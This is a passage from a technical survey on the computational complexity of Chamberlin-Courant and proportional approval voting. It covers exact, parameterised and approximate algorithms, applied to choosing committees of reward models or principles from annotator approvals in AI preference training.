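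Yang and Wang could not determine whether PAV is also FPT in its total score. Two groups have since independently proved that it is, both using colour-coding. Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *More Efforts Towards Fixed-Parameter Approximability of Multiwinner Rules*, colour the candidates as well as the annotators, with one candidate colour per seat. Their algorithm tries every possible pattern of approvals between the two sets of colours, and for each pattern looks for a candidate of each colour whose supporters include all the required annotator colours. These supporters may differ from those of the committee it is trying to match. This can't lower the score, because approvals spread over several annotators count for at least as much as the same number from one.

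The number of colours depends on k, so Gupta and colleagues also need to limit k in terms of s. If there are enough seats and some ballot approves at least 3^s candidates, electing candidates from that ballot alone reaches a score of s, because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N is larger than the natural logarithm of N. If every ballot is shorter, at most about s annotators need approved winners, so at most about s × 3^s seats matter.

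Lassota and Sornat colour each approval to mark whether it is an annotator's first, second or later one, and so whether it is worth 1, 1/2 or less. They replace each annotator with many copies, and an approval worth 1/2 covers half as many copies as one worth 1. This turns PAV into a covering problem like CC. Their algorithm works for every Thiele rule, and its running time grows only linearly with the number of annotators.

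Neither algorithm seems practical. With two seats and ten annotators to satisfy, the method of Gupta and colleagues has a bound of about 4 × 10^17 steps, multiplied by a further factor that depends on the size of the election. Even without that factor, this many steps would take about 13 years at a billion steps per second, even if there were only four responses and therefore six possible committees.

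The more serious problem for training is that a good committee has a high score. If a developer wants to cover 90 per cent of PRISM's 1,500 annotators, s is 1,350, and (2e)^1,350 has nearly a thousand digits. PAV's best score is at least as high as CC's, because every covered annotator contributes at least one point. The total score is small only if there are few annotators or most of them have no acceptable target.

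Rescaling the score does not help either. Lassota and Sornat note that dividing all the weights by k would cap the total at the largest number of supporters any candidate has. But PAV is NP-hard even when that number is three, so an algorithm that was fast whenever the rescaled score was low would solve these NP-hard cases in polynomial time.

### Short ballots and candidates with few supporters

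CC and PAV are NP-hard even when each ballot names only two candidates, but both take polynomial time if no candidate has more than two supporters.

For CC, Yang and Wang draw each annotator as a point and each candidate as a line between its two supporters, then find a maximum matching, the largest set of lines no two of which share a point. Each candidate in the matching covers two new annotators, the most any candidate can cover. If the matching has at least k candidates, any k of them are optimal. Otherwise all the matched candidates win, and each remaining seat can cover at most one more annotator. In the earlier ring of five annotators, a maximum matching has two candidates, who cover four annotators, and a third candidate covers the fifth.

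PAV is harder because a winner still adds half a point for an annotator who already has one approved winner. Lassota and Sornat rewrite the standard integer program for the cases Yang and Wang left open, in which ballots have three or more names. If every candidate has exactly two supporters, k winners receive 2k approvals. The program can therefore require the annotators' y variables to add up to 2k, instead of counting the winners directly. Each variable then appears in exactly two constraints, with a coefficient of 1 or −1, and polynomial-time methods for matching can solve programs of this form. For candidates with only one supporter, Lassota and Sornat add a dummy annotator who approves them but doesn't affect the score.

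Most candidates with so few supporters are ones that hardly anyone was asked about. In PRISM, only one person judged each response, so no response can have two supporters. Each prompt's election has only one voter, so it is trivial.

Limiting both the number of seats and the number of supporters per candidate allows somewhat larger elections. If each candidate has at most D supporters, k winners can cover at most kD annotators. This limits the score, so the algorithm for low scores solves CC in 2^O(kD) steps. For PAV, Yang and Wang also had to limit the length of the ballots. The two newer papers remove that condition, but the running time Lassota and Sornat prove has k! in the exponent. With four seats and 100 supporters per candidate, that exponent is in the millions.

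Again, the parameter must be large for a committee to be useful. If k winners cover s annotators, at least one winner has s/k or more supporters. For example, if four reward targets cover 1,350 annotators, at least one target has 338 or more supporters.

Limiting both the number of seats k and the length of ballots does not help in general, since both rules remain W[1]-hard in k even with two names per ballot. It does help for CC if the committee must also cover nearly every annotator. The earlier search, which tries each candidate on an uncovered annotator's ballot in turn, then needs only the extra option of leaving that annotator out. Each choice uses up a seat or a permitted omission, which limits the depth of the search.

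Suppose 1,500 annotators approve at most three of 1,000 candidates each, and four winners may leave out at most 150 people. The search then has at most about 1.8 billion cases, compared with 41 billion possible committees. This reduction is useful, but it would disappear with longer ballots, since 20 names per ballot could produce 3.6 trillion cases.

Yang and Wang also consider elections with few losers and few supporters per candidate. If ten candidates lose, anyone who approves more than ten must approve at least one winner, so for CC the program can ignore those annotators. It then picks the candidate who is the only one approved on the fewest remaining ballots. If that candidate and every candidate who shares a supporter with it won, the program could replace it with some loser without reducing coverage. So it can assume that at least one of them loses, and try each in turn. With three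 supporters per candidate and ten losers, this gives at most 30^10, or about 6 × 10^14, cases. Whether PAV is FPT in the same two quantities still appears to be open.

Long ballots make this CC election even simpler for a developer who wants to drop ten of 133 written principles. If every participant approves at least 11 principles, any 123 principles will include at least one of each participant's choices, so all committees tie. The developer would need PAV or another rule to choose among them.

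### Approval graphs that resemble trees

Some elections are easier to solve because they split into independent groups. Suppose a company collects 133 principles in five languages, about 27 in each, and people approve principles only in their own language. A program can find the best set of each size within each language, then decide how many seats each language gets. Each language has about 134 million subsets of principles, so a complete search for CC takes around a minute in total. But if some participants also approve principles in other languages, the groups are no longer independent.

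Treewidth extends this approach to graphs whose parts are linked at only a few points. To define it, we put the approval graph's points, which are the annotators and candidates, into overlapping groups called bags and arrange the bags in a tree. Every point must be in at least one bag, and each annotator must share a bag with each candidate they approve. If two bags contain the same point, so must every bag on the path between them. The width of the arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth w is the smallest width of any arrangement.

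A tree has a treewidth of 1, while the nine-annotator example has a treewidth of 2. Each of the six annotators who approve a and b can share a bag with those two candidates, such as {a, b, annotator 1}, and the other three annotators need bags of only two points. A treewidth of 1 is impossible because a and b share several supporters, which creates loops in the graph.

A bag separates the parts of the graph on either side of it, so an algorithm can work through the tree one bag at a time. Yang and Wang's algorithm for CC keeps a table for each bag, with an entry for every combination of which candidates in the bag win, which annotators in the bag are covered, and how many seats the part of the graph processed so far has used. Each entry records the best possible score for that part with that combination. The algorithm doesn't need to store anything else about how it reached that score.

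When two branches of the tree meet, an annotator in the shared bag may be covered by a winner from either branch or from both. The program tries the possible combinations and subtracts anyone it has counted twice. There are about 2^w combinations for each of about 2^w entries, so this takes about 4^w steps, ignoring polynomial factors. This assumes a suitable tree of bags is already available. Finding the best one is NP-hard, but good heuristics exist.

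For PAV, the table has to record how many approved winners each annotator in the bag has. This number ranges from 0 to k, so there are up to about (k + 1)^w entries. With a treewidth of ten and four seats, that is about 10 million, compared with about a thousand for CC. The algorithm is therefore FPT in w and k together, but only XP in w alone, since k can grow with the number of candidates. Yang and Wang ask whether PAV is FPT in treewidth alone, and nobody seems to have answered. Short ballots avoid the problem, because an annotator who approves three candidates can have at most three approved winners.

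Avramidis and colleagues prove that finding the winners under Thiele rules is NP-hard for one class of elections defined by a tree representation. Having such a representation is a different property from having low treewidth.

### Treewidth and the number of approvals

Treewidth is at least the smallest number of links that any point in the graph has. The proof starts by removing every bag whose points are all in a neighbouring bag. A bag at the end of a branch must then contain a point that is in no other bag, or it would have been removed. Each of that point's neighbours must share a bag with it, so they are all in this one. If the point has 30 neighbours, the bag has at least 31 members, so the width is at least 30.

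If every annotator approves at least 30 reward models and every reward model has at least 30 supporters, the treewidth is at least 30. The CC algorithm then needs about 4^30, or 10^18, steps, which would take 37 years at a billion steps per second.

Annotators' profiles are much worse. If the average ballot in Community Alignment has 181 names, the 3,603 annotators and 3,603 candidates have an average of 181 links each. Every graph contains a part in which each point has at least half the whole graph's average number of links, and the graph's treewidth is at least the smallest number of links any point has within that part. The treewidth here is therefore at least 91, even after removing any people with unusual views who have hardly any links, and 4^91 is about 6 × 10^54.

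Short ballots don't guarantee a low treewidth either. Suppose 3,000 annotators each approve two of 100 candidates at random. The average candidate then has at least one supporter in common with about 45 others. Replacing each annotator with a link between their two candidates can't raise the treewidth, and by the same argument as for profiles, the new graph's treewidth is likely to be at least 22. If each annotator approves only one candidate, the treewidth is 1, but then counting approvals is enough.

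These are lower bounds for invented or assumed ballots. Yang and Wang knew of no study that had measured the treewidth of real approval graphs. Developers could estimate it for their own data with existing heuristics, but they can often tell beforehand from the number of approvals that it will be too large.

### Matching size

Yang and Wang also study α, the size of a maximum matching in the approval graph, which is the largest number of approvals that can be chosen so that no annotator or candidate appears twice. Treewidth is at most α, so the treewidth algorithm solves CC in about 4^α steps.

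For PAV, the algorithm tries every way of choosing winners among the α candidates in the matching. An annotator outside the matching can't approve a candidate outside it, since adding that approval would make the matching larger. Choosing the winners inside the matching therefore fixes the scores of all annotators outside it. The integer program for few annotators can then solve the remaining PAV election, which has only α annotators.

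Matching size is small only if every approval involves one of a few annotators or candidates. In feedback data, it will often equal the number of candidates or annotators, whichever is smaller. With 100 candidates, α is 100 whenever each candidate has at least 100 supporters, because each can be paired with a different supporter. The CC algorithm would then need 4^100 steps, while trying every subset of candidates takes only 2^100. Matching size is more interesting in theory, because it gives an FPT result for PAV that doesn't depend on the number of seats.

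### Typical values in feedback data

The table below lists the results for each parameter. "Settled" marks results that go beyond those in Yang and Wang's summary table. Running times omit polynomial factors.

| Parameter | CC | PAV | Typical value in feedback data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators (n) | 2^O(n) | FPT, double exponential | about 4 to 10 per prompt; 1,500 to 3,603 per training run |
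| Different ballots (t) | 2^t | FPT, double exponential | at most 15 for four responses; often close to n for 100 or more candidates |
| Total score (s) | 2^O(s) | FPT; settled by Gupta and colleagues and by Lassota and Sornat | close to n or higher if the committee is good |
| Ballot length | NP-hard from two names | NP-hard from two names | 1 for single choices; about 181 for profiles |
| Supporters per candidate | polynomial up to two, NP-hard from three | the same; settled by Lassota and Sornat for two supporters and longer ballots | at most 1 in PRISM; hundreds for a widely accepted target |
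| Seats and ballot length | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard | 2 to 10 seats; 1 to 181 names |
| Seats and supporters | FPT | FPT; settled by Gupta and colleagues and by Lassota and Sornat | 2 to 10 seats; often hundreds of supporters |
| Losers and supporters | FPT | open | ten losers if developers drop a few principles; often hundreds of supporters |
| Treewidth (w) | 4^w | FPT together with k; open for w alone | at most 4 for four responses; at least 91 for profiles with 181 names per ballot |
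| Matching size (α) | 4^α | FPT | often the smaller of n and m |

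## What if annotators or candidates can be placed on a line?

An election can also be easy to compute because its ballots follow a pattern, however many annotators and candidates there are. Disagreements about chatbots often seem to follow one. People differ in how cautious they want a response to be, and someone who accepts two levels of caution will usually accept the levels in between. If the candidates can be put in a single order so that each annotator approves an unbroken stretch of it, CC and PAV can be computed exactly in polynomial time for any number of seats.

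### Candidate intervals and voter intervals

An election has a candidate-interval order if the candidates can be arranged in a line so that every ballot is an unbroken stretch of it. Suppose a user asks about combining two medicines, and the five candidate responses, from most cautious to most permissive, are a refusal, a referral to a pharmacist, a general warning, doses with warnings, and doses without warnings. An annotator who approves the middle three approves an unbroken stretch, but one who approves only the first and last leaves a gap in this line.

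A voter-interval order instead lines up the annotators so that each candidate's supporters are next to each other. Lassota and Sornat suggest ordering by age, income or education. For the question about medicines, the order might follow medical knowledge, from laypeople to pharmacists.

An election can have one kind of order without the other. In the earlier example with ten annotators and a threshold of 6, five people approve {x, y}, three approve {y, z} and two approve {w, y}. A candidate order would have to put y directly beside x, z and w, but a candidate in a line has at most two neighbours. The annotators can still be ordered group by group, because everyone supports y and exactly one group supports each of the other candidates. With a threshold of 7, every ballot has one name and both kinds of order exist, so the choice of threshold can create or destroy an order.

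### Why the LP relaxation is exact for candidate intervals

Under CC, a program can use a candidate order by choosing winners from left to right. Suppose it last chose p and is now testing g, further to the right. Anyone who approves both g and a winner to the left of p must also approve p, because each person approves a consecutive run of candidates. The number of people g newly covers therefore depends on p but not on the earlier winners, so the program only has to store the best result for each last winner and number of seats used.

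Betzler and colleagues found a method of this kind that takes about nm² steps. If 3,603 annotators' profiles serve as both voters and candidates, it takes 47 seconds at a billion steps per second, whereas exhaustive search for eight seats would take billions of years. *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules* gives an algorithm that takes little longer than reading the ballots, provided the order is known.

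The shortcut fails for PAV because the value of g also depends on how many earlier winners each supporter approves. In 2015, Elkind and Lackner conjectured that PAV stays NP-hard even with a candidate order. Peters (2016) disproved this in *Single-Peakedness and Total Unimodularity* by showing that the LP relaxation of the standard integer program always has an optimal solution that is an actual committee.

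The proof uses the fact that a linear program with a best solution has one at a corner of the region its constraints allow. At a corner, enough constraints hold exactly to determine every variable, so the variables solve a system of linear equations. Cramer's rule, a standard formula for such systems, gives each variable as a fraction whose denominator is the determinant of the system. If the equations contain only whole numbers and the determinant is 1 or −1, every variable is a whole number.

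A matrix is totally unimodular if every square matrix formed from some of its rows and columns has determinant −1, 0 or 1. Every corner is then a whole-number solution. The ballots form a matrix with a row for each annotator, a column for each candidate and a 1 for each approval. A candidate order gives this property because, with the columns in that order, the 1s in each row are consecutive, and they stay consecutive in any square matrix formed from some of the rows and columns.

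Now subtract from each column the one to its left, starting at the right-hand end. This doesn't change the determinant, but it reduces each row's stretch to a 1 where it starts and a −1 just after it ends. A stretch that reaches the last column leaves only the 1. Three cases are possible:

- If some row is all zeros, the determinant is 0.
- If every row has both a 1 and a −1, the columns add up to zero, so the determinant is again 0.
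- Otherwise, some row has a single non-zero entry. Deleting that entry's row and column leaves a smaller matrix of the same kind, whose determinant differs at most in sign. Repeating the argument gives −1, 0 or 1.

The committee-size constraint adds a row of 1s, which is also an unbroken stretch. The y variables add only columns with a single non-zero entry, so they don't affect the property either.

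Developers don't need to know the candidate order, or even whether one exists. As Peters points out, a standard solver starts with the LP relaxation, so it finds the winners immediately if there is such an order. Otherwise, it continues with branch and bound and still finds the right answer. The immediate result depends on the formulation, however, and isn't guaranteed for programs that use large constants to switch constraints on and off.

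### A matrix that breaks the argument for voter intervals

The ten annotators with a voter-interval order show what goes wrong. Identical ballots need only one row each:

| | y | x | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five annotators | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three annotators | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two annotators | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Committee size | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top three rows are the 3-by-4 matrix that Avramidis and colleagues use as their counterexample. These rows are totally unimodular because the 1s in each column are consecutive. Consecutive 1s in columns work as well as in rows, since transposing a square matrix doesn't change its determinant. Adding the row for committee size breaks this property. Subtracting the other three rows from it leaves −2, 0, 0, 0, so the determinant of the full matrix is 2.

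A determinant of 2 permits solutions with half seats. Suppose there are two seats and each annotator's approved shares add up to exactly one seat. Then y + x, y + z and y + w all equal 1, while the four shares add up to 2, and the only solution gives every candidate half a seat. Under CC, two approved halves count as full coverage, so this solution scores 10, the same as the real committee {x, y}, and a solver could return either.

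This doesn't make the problem hard. Polynomial-time algorithms already existed for CC when voters can be placed on a line, but whether PAV had one was an open question for more than ten years.

### The two solutions of 2026

Manurangsi and Sornat (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Thiele Voting Rules with Voter Interval Preferences*, replace the row that fixes the committee size with a penalty for each seat. Without that row the matrix is totally unimodular, so solving the program gives the best committee for any given penalty. Raising the penalty never makes the best committee larger, so a binary search can look for a penalty at which k candidates win.

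In the example, the best PAV scores for one to four seats are 10, 12.5, 14 and 15. Subtracting a penalty of 2 per seat gives 8, 8.5, 8 and 7, so the program elects two candidates.

Manurangsi and Sornat prove that with a voter order, each extra seat adds no more to the best score than the one before. Every committee size is therefore the best at some per-seat penalty, which this approach requires. Their proof takes any two committees and builds one of intermediate size that scores at least as high as linear interpolation between their scores.

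The construction pools the stretches of supporters from both committees, sorts all the starting points and all the end points, and pairs them up again in order. Each annotator then belongs to a consecutive run of the new stretches, so dealing these out alternately into two groups divides each annotator's approvals as evenly as possible. Because the weights are non-increasing, an even split is best, so at least one of the two groups scores well enough. Swapping the end points back then recovers real candidates without lowering that group's score. If several sizes tie at the right price, the algorithm uses the same construction to combine a committee that is too small with one that is too large.

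Google's AI model Gemini contributed the main ideas. It first proposed an incorrect algorithm, and when the researchers pointed out the mistake, it suggested adding a penalty for each seat. Its proof that extra seats add less and less was also wrong, and several attempts to fix it failed. The researchers then restated that claim as a separate problem, and Gemini Deep Think proved it in its first response. They still had to extend the proof and handle candidates who belong to both committees, because Gemini's version could have elected those candidates twice.

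Avramidis and colleagues solved the problem independently and kept the size constraint. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Solve the LP relaxation, which may give some candidates a fraction of a seat.
2. Look for a candidate with less than a full seat who dominates another with more than zero. Move the dominated candidate's share to the dominating one until one has a full seat or the other has nothing. Repeat until no such pair is left.
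3. Elect everyone with a full seat and exclude everyone with none.
4. Solve the LP relaxation again for the remaining candidates and seats. An annotator who already has two approved winners now starts at the third weight.

No shift in step 2 can lower the score, since everyone who approves the dominated candidate also approves the candidate who receives the share. Moving shares first between the pair with the greatest difference in supporters keeps the number of shifts polynomial.

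After step 3, no remaining candidate dominates another, so no candidate's stretch of supporters contains another's unless the two are identical. Sorting the candidates by where their support starts therefore also sorts them by where it ends. For any annotator, the candidates whose support has started by that annotator's position form the first part of this order, and those whose support has not yet ended form the last part. The annotator approves the candidates in both parts, which form an unbroken stretch. The remaining candidates thus have a candidate-interval order, and the LP relaxation in step 4 has a whole-number solution.

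Suppose the solver gives y, x, z and w half a seat each. Candidate y dominates the other three and differs most from w, so the algorithm moves w's half to y, leaving y with a full seat and x and z with half each. It then elects y and gives the last seat to x or z. Either choice is optimal under CC because y already covers everyone.

PAV doesn't need the shifts. Avramidis and colleagues prove that if the weights are positive and strictly decreasing, as PAV's are, every optimal corner is a real committee. An ordinary solver that returns a corner therefore finds the PAV winners directly. CC lacks this guarantee because its zero weights allow optimal corners with half seats.

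### Ranges, circles and trees

The algorithm of Avramidis and colleagues also works when annotators and candidates both occupy ranges on the same line. Suppose each annotator accepts a range of caution levels, and each reward model favours responses across a range of levels. Annotators might approve a reward model if the two ranges overlap, or only if the model's whole range lies inside their own. Winners are easy to find under either rule, and any election produced by the overlap rule can also be produced by the containment rule. Annotators can also have different weights, so one person's second approved reward model could count for more than another's.

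Candidates can also be arranged in a circle, with each annotator approving an unbroken arc. *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules* reports that every Thiele rule can still be computed in polynomial time in this case. The earlier ring of five annotators fits on a circle, although it cannot be arranged on a line.

Avramidis and colleagues consider elections on a tree instead of a line. Each annotator and each candidate occupies a connected part of the tree, and annotators approve the candidates whose parts overlap theirs. CC is NP-hard in these elections even if the tree is a star, with one centre and many branches. Any set of ballots can be represented on a star by placing each candidate at the tip of its own branch and giving each annotator the centre plus the tips of the candidates they approve. A fast algorithm for stars would therefore solve every CC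 election.

*Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules* cites an algorithm for CC that applies when the candidates are the points of a tree and each ballot is a connected part of it. The exponent in its running time grows with the number of branch tips, so a tree with three or four long branches may still be manageable.

### Orders with a few exceptions

Some candidates may not fit an otherwise clear order. *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules* gives the example of new politicians whom voters can't yet place between left and right. If responses are ordered by caution, a joke might not fit because some people at every level of caution enjoy it.

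Suppose a developer knows a set D of candidates whose removal leaves a candidate-interval order. The program can try every choice of winners from D, adjust the annotators' weights for the winners they already approve, and solve the remaining election as before. The running time is 2^|D| times a polynomial. If each election takes one second, the program needs at most 17 minutes when D has ten candidates. With twenty candidates in D, it could need 12 days. But if there are only four seats, it can skip every choice of more than four winners, so it solves only 6,196 elections in less than two hours.

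Sornat and colleagues proved that if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no algorithm for CC can replace the 2 with a smaller number. Their bound of 1.99^m steps relies on the same assumption. They had no matching result for PAV.

Finding the smallest suitable D is NP-hard, even when each annotator approves at most two candidates. Finding one within a factor of 2.72 of the smallest size is also NP-hard. Developers would need to guess the exceptions from what they know about the candidates.

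The method also does little against careless annotators. Suppose 1,500 people vote on 100 responses with a perfect order, but each approval or blank has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. About 60 per cent of the ballots would have a gap or a stray approval. These errors would affect nearly every response, so almost all the responses would have to go into D. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotations can also come from people with no underlying preference on the matter, which would add further errors.

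### Do annotators differ along one axis?

The evidence is mixed on whether one axis is enough within a single topic, though the idea sounds plausible. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared writing by reasoning models and other models. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.070 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One annotator preferred the reasoning models 70 to 80 per cent of the time on most qualities, while another chose them overall only 37 per cent of the time.

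Low agreement alone could come from a single axis, because people at opposite ends of a line disagree about most things. But the researchers fitted a separate regression to each annotator's choices and found that annotators gave different weights to the qualities they were judging. This suggests that annotators differ along several axes even within one writing task.

*Who Owns That?* (2026) compared people's and language models' judgements about who owns what in various scenarios. It used principal component analysis, which looks for the few combined measures that account for most of the differences between respondents. Explaining 80 per cent of the variance took 18 components for 108 sets of human answers and 14 for the models' answers. If models' answers to other questions are also less varied than people's, elections with simulated annotators may look more orderly than elections with real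 ones.

A large number of components is only weak evidence against an interval order. If 100 annotators each approve a different one of 100 candidates, any order of the candidates works, yet explaining 80 per cent of the variance takes 80 components. Random errors also add components.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that repeated judgements of the same input often form clusters or opposing camps instead of scattering around an average. This pattern is compatible with an interval order. For example, if the camps approve entirely different candidates and everyone within a camp submits the same ballot, both the annotators and the candidates have such an order.

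Ratings of AI models seem to have fewer dimensions than the questionnaires that collect them. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reduced 30 measures to four factors, and some qualities that were meant to be distinct, such as task effectiveness and reasoning, were statistically indistinguishable. This shows which qualities go together in the ratings, but annotators could still disagree about how much each factor matters.

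The most direct evidence about differences between annotators comes from low-rank reward models, which describe each person as a mixture of a few shared reward functions, as Freedman does. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested such a model on 1,286 PRISM participants, with about four training examples each. The model correctly predicted a person's preferred response 71.0 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent for a single reward model fitted to everyone. On summaries of Reddit posts, where all the annotators did the same kind of task, the gain was only about three to six percentage points.

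Bose and colleagues also report accuracies of about 94 per cent or more with simulated users, but they created those users by mixing ten existing reward models, so the preferences had few dimensions by design. The PRISM result is more informative, but it shows only that a few shared functions predict people's choices better than one does, not that one axis is enough.

A single axis seems unlikely to fit all topics, since someone who wants cautious medical advice may want blunt political debate. Even if each topic had a perfect order, a ballot covering two topics could consist of two separate stretches of the line. Allowing up to two stretches per ballot removes the tractability guarantee, because this includes every ballot that approves two candidates, and CC and PAV are already NP-hard for those ballots.

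### Why a few dimensions don't guarantee an order

A low-rank model gives an interval order in one special case. Suppose it has two shared reward functions, one for caution and one for detail, and each person's two weights add up to 1. A single number, the weight on detail, then describes each person. As that weight rises, a candidate's reward changes linearly, so if everyone approves candidates above the same threshold, each candidate's supporters form an unbroken stretch of annotators. The same holds if everyone approves every candidate within two points of their own favourite.

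The order can disappear if people differ in strictness. In this example, the middle annotator gives both functions equal weight:

| Weight on detail | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

With a threshold of 6 for everyone, the ballots are {a, b}, {a, b, c} and {a, c}, which fit the order b, a, c. If the middle annotator approves only scores of at least 7, that ballot becomes {b, c}. Each pair of candidates now appears on a ballot without the third, so every pair would have to be adjacent in the order. No order of the candidates or the annotators works, even though one number still describes each person's tastes.

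With three shared functions, the same three ballots can arise even if everyone is equally strict. Let a, b and c each score 1 on a different function and 0 on the other two, and let each annotator split their weight equally between two functions. Every annotator then gives two candidates a reward of 1/2 and the third a reward of 0. Although low-rank models describe preferences compactly, they don't in general make the election easy to solve.

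An election without an interval order can still be quick to solve, as Szufa and colleagues' artificial elections in a square were. But their elections on a sphere show that having only a few dimensions doesn't guarantee a quick solution.

Responses to a single prompt are the candidates most likely to fit on a line, but exhaustive search is already fast for them. An order would save the most time for reward models and annotators' profiles, but these usually cover many topics and so are the least likely to have one. The most promising case is probably a long list of written principles about one contested issue, such as how much medical detail to give. A developer could run the standard PAV program on the approvals and check whether the LP relaxation already gives a committee with no fractional members.

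## What is lost by accepting an approximate committee?

Developers who can't compute the best committee can quickly find a good one. For CC, the usual method is a greedy algorithm, which fills one seat at a time with the candidate who covers the most annotators not yet covered. With 3,603 annotators' profiles and eight seats, it makes fewer than 29,000 comparisons and takes a few milliseconds. Its committee always covers at least 63 per cent as many annotators as the best one.

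### Why the greedy algorithm reaches 63 per cent

Suppose the best committee covers OPT annotators and the greedy algorithm has covered G so far. The k members of the best committee together cover at least OPT − G of the people still uncovered, so at least one of them covers (OPT − G)/k or more. The greedy choice covers at least as many. Each seat therefore removes at least 1/k of the remaining shortfall, which gives:

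shortfall after k seats ≤ (1 − 1/k)^k × OPT ≤ OPT/e

The greedy committee covers at least 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent, of OPT. The guarantee is higher for small committees: 75 per cent for two seats, 70 per cent for three and 66 per cent for eight.

The greedy algorithm can miss the best committee when a compromise is popular. Suppose six of twelve annotators approve p and the other six approve q, while four from each group also approve x. With two seats, the algorithm first picks x, which has eight supporters, and then p or q, which adds two more. This covers ten annotators, but p and q together would cover all twelve.

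A greedy algorithm for PAV, which always adds the candidate who raises the score most, has the same 63 per cent guarantee. The same argument applies because the amount a candidate would add to the score never grows as others join the committee.

### Can a fast algorithm do better for CC?

Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a share of the best coverage that exceeds 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) by any fixed margin. Manurangsi (2019), in *Tight Running Time Lower Bounds for Strong Inapproximability of Maximum k-Coverage*, extended this limit to much slower algorithms. Beating 63 per cent takes more than f(k) · N^o(k) steps for input size N and any function f, even if some k candidates cover everyone, so the exponent has to grow in proportion to the number of seats, k, as it does in exhaustive search. *Tight Approximation Guarantees for Concave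 Coverage Problems* (2020) proves a similar limit for a class of rules that includes PAV, for which the ratio is higher.

Both extensions assume the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis (Gap-ETH), which states that no subexponential algorithm can distinguish 3-SAT problems whose conditions can all hold from those in which a fixed share must fail. A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT would do that, so the refutation of ETH refutes Gap-ETH too. *Almost Optimal Time Lower Bound for Approximating Parameterized Clique, CSP, and More* (2024) had weakened the assumption to ETH for some fixed ratio, which no longer helps. Whether an FPT algorithm can beat 63 per cent therefore appears to be open again. Feige's result still stands because it needs only P ≠ NP.

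### Rounding a fractional committee for PAV

Polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee about 79 per cent of the best PAV score. Dudycz, Manurangsi, Marcinkowski and Sornat found the first such algorithm in 2020 and proved that guaranteeing more is NP-hard. *Finding Representative and Approximately Efficient Committees* (Peters, Vaish and Yadav, 2026) uses a variant that is easier to explain.

Like the LP relaxation, it starts with a fractional committee, which can give a candidate only a share of a seat. Suppose each candidate wins independently with a probability equal to their share. If an annotator's approved candidates have many tiny shares that add up to one seat, the number of approved winners roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1:

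| Approved winners | Probability | CC score | PAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 36.8% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 18.4% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 1 | 1.83 |
| 4 or more | 1.9% | 1 | at least 2.08 |
| Average | | 0.632 | 0.796 |

An actual committee with one approved winner would give this annotator a score of 1, so the averages are the two ratios, 63 per cent for CC and 79 per cent for PAV. PAV's ratio is higher because PAV gives some credit for a second approved winner. One approved winner is the worst case, since the ratio is higher for annotators who would have more approved winners.

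For a fractional committee, let uᵢ be the sum of the shares given to the candidates annotator i approves, and let h(u) be the average PAV score when the number of approved winners is Poisson with mean u. The algorithm finds the fractional committee that maximises Σᵢ h(uᵢ), which it can do in polynomial time because h is concave. The actual committee with the highest PAV score is one of the options, and its value under h is at least 0.79 times that score, so the maximum is at least that high.

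The algorithm then uses a method called pipage rounding to turn the shares into whole seats without losing score. It takes two candidates with fractional shares and moves share from one to the other until one of them has a full seat or none. Two candidates can duplicate each other but never add more together than separately, so the expected score along this shift is a convex curve, which is highest at one end or the other. The algorithm moves to that end and repeats with another pair until no fractions are left.

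### A high score can still leave a group out

A committee can come very close to the best PAV score and still violate JR. Suppose 100 annotators elect a committee of ten. Ninety of them approve the same ten candidates, and the other ten approve only z. Electing the majority's ten candidates gives a PAV score of 263.6. Replacing one of them with z raises the score to 264.6, the best possible. The first committee has 99.6 per cent of the best score but violates JR, because the ten annotators who approve z are exactly a tenth of the electorate and have no approved winner. Peters and colleagues also give an election in which the algorithm of Dudycz and colleagues violates JR.

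The greedy algorithm for CC always satisfies justified representation (JR). If it left at least n/k annotators uncovered who all approved some candidate c, then electing c at any step would have covered at least n/k new annotators. Each candidate it chose must have covered at least as many, so its k choices would have covered all n annotators, a contradiction. Greedy CC may cover fewer annotators than exact CC, but in every group of at least n/k annotators who approve a common candidate, at least one still approves a committee member.

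### Local search for PAV

Local search provides stronger representation than that. It starts with any committee and keeps swapping a member for an unelected candidate as long as doing so raises the PAV score by at least n/k². *A Lower Bound for Local Search Proportional Approval Voting* (Kraiczy and Elkind, 2024) credits this threshold to a 2018 paper by Haris Aziz and co-authors.

Each swap raises the PAV score by at least n/k², and the score cannot exceed n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k), its value if everyone approved every member. The search can therefore make at most k²(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) swaps, however many annotators vote. With eight seats, the limit is 173 swaps. Checking every possible swap each time would take seconds for 3,603 profiles.

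The threshold is also low enough to preserve EJR+, and therefore EJR. The argument extends the earlier proof for PAV. Suppose a group of ℓ · n/k annotators breaks EJR+ because of an unelected candidate c. We add up the changes in score over all k swaps that bring in c:

- Someone in the group who approves j members gains 1/(j + 1) in each of the k − j swaps that remove a member they don't approve. The other swaps leave their score unchanged. Since j is at most ℓ − 1, they gain at least (k − ℓ + 1)/ℓ in total.
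- Anyone outside the group who approves j members loses at most 1/j in each of j swaps, so at most 1 in total.

The gains total at least (n/k)(k − ℓ + 1) and the losses at most n − ℓ · n/k, so the net gain is at least n/k. At least one of the k swaps must therefore gain n/k² or more, so the search would not have stopped. A larger group increases the net gain.

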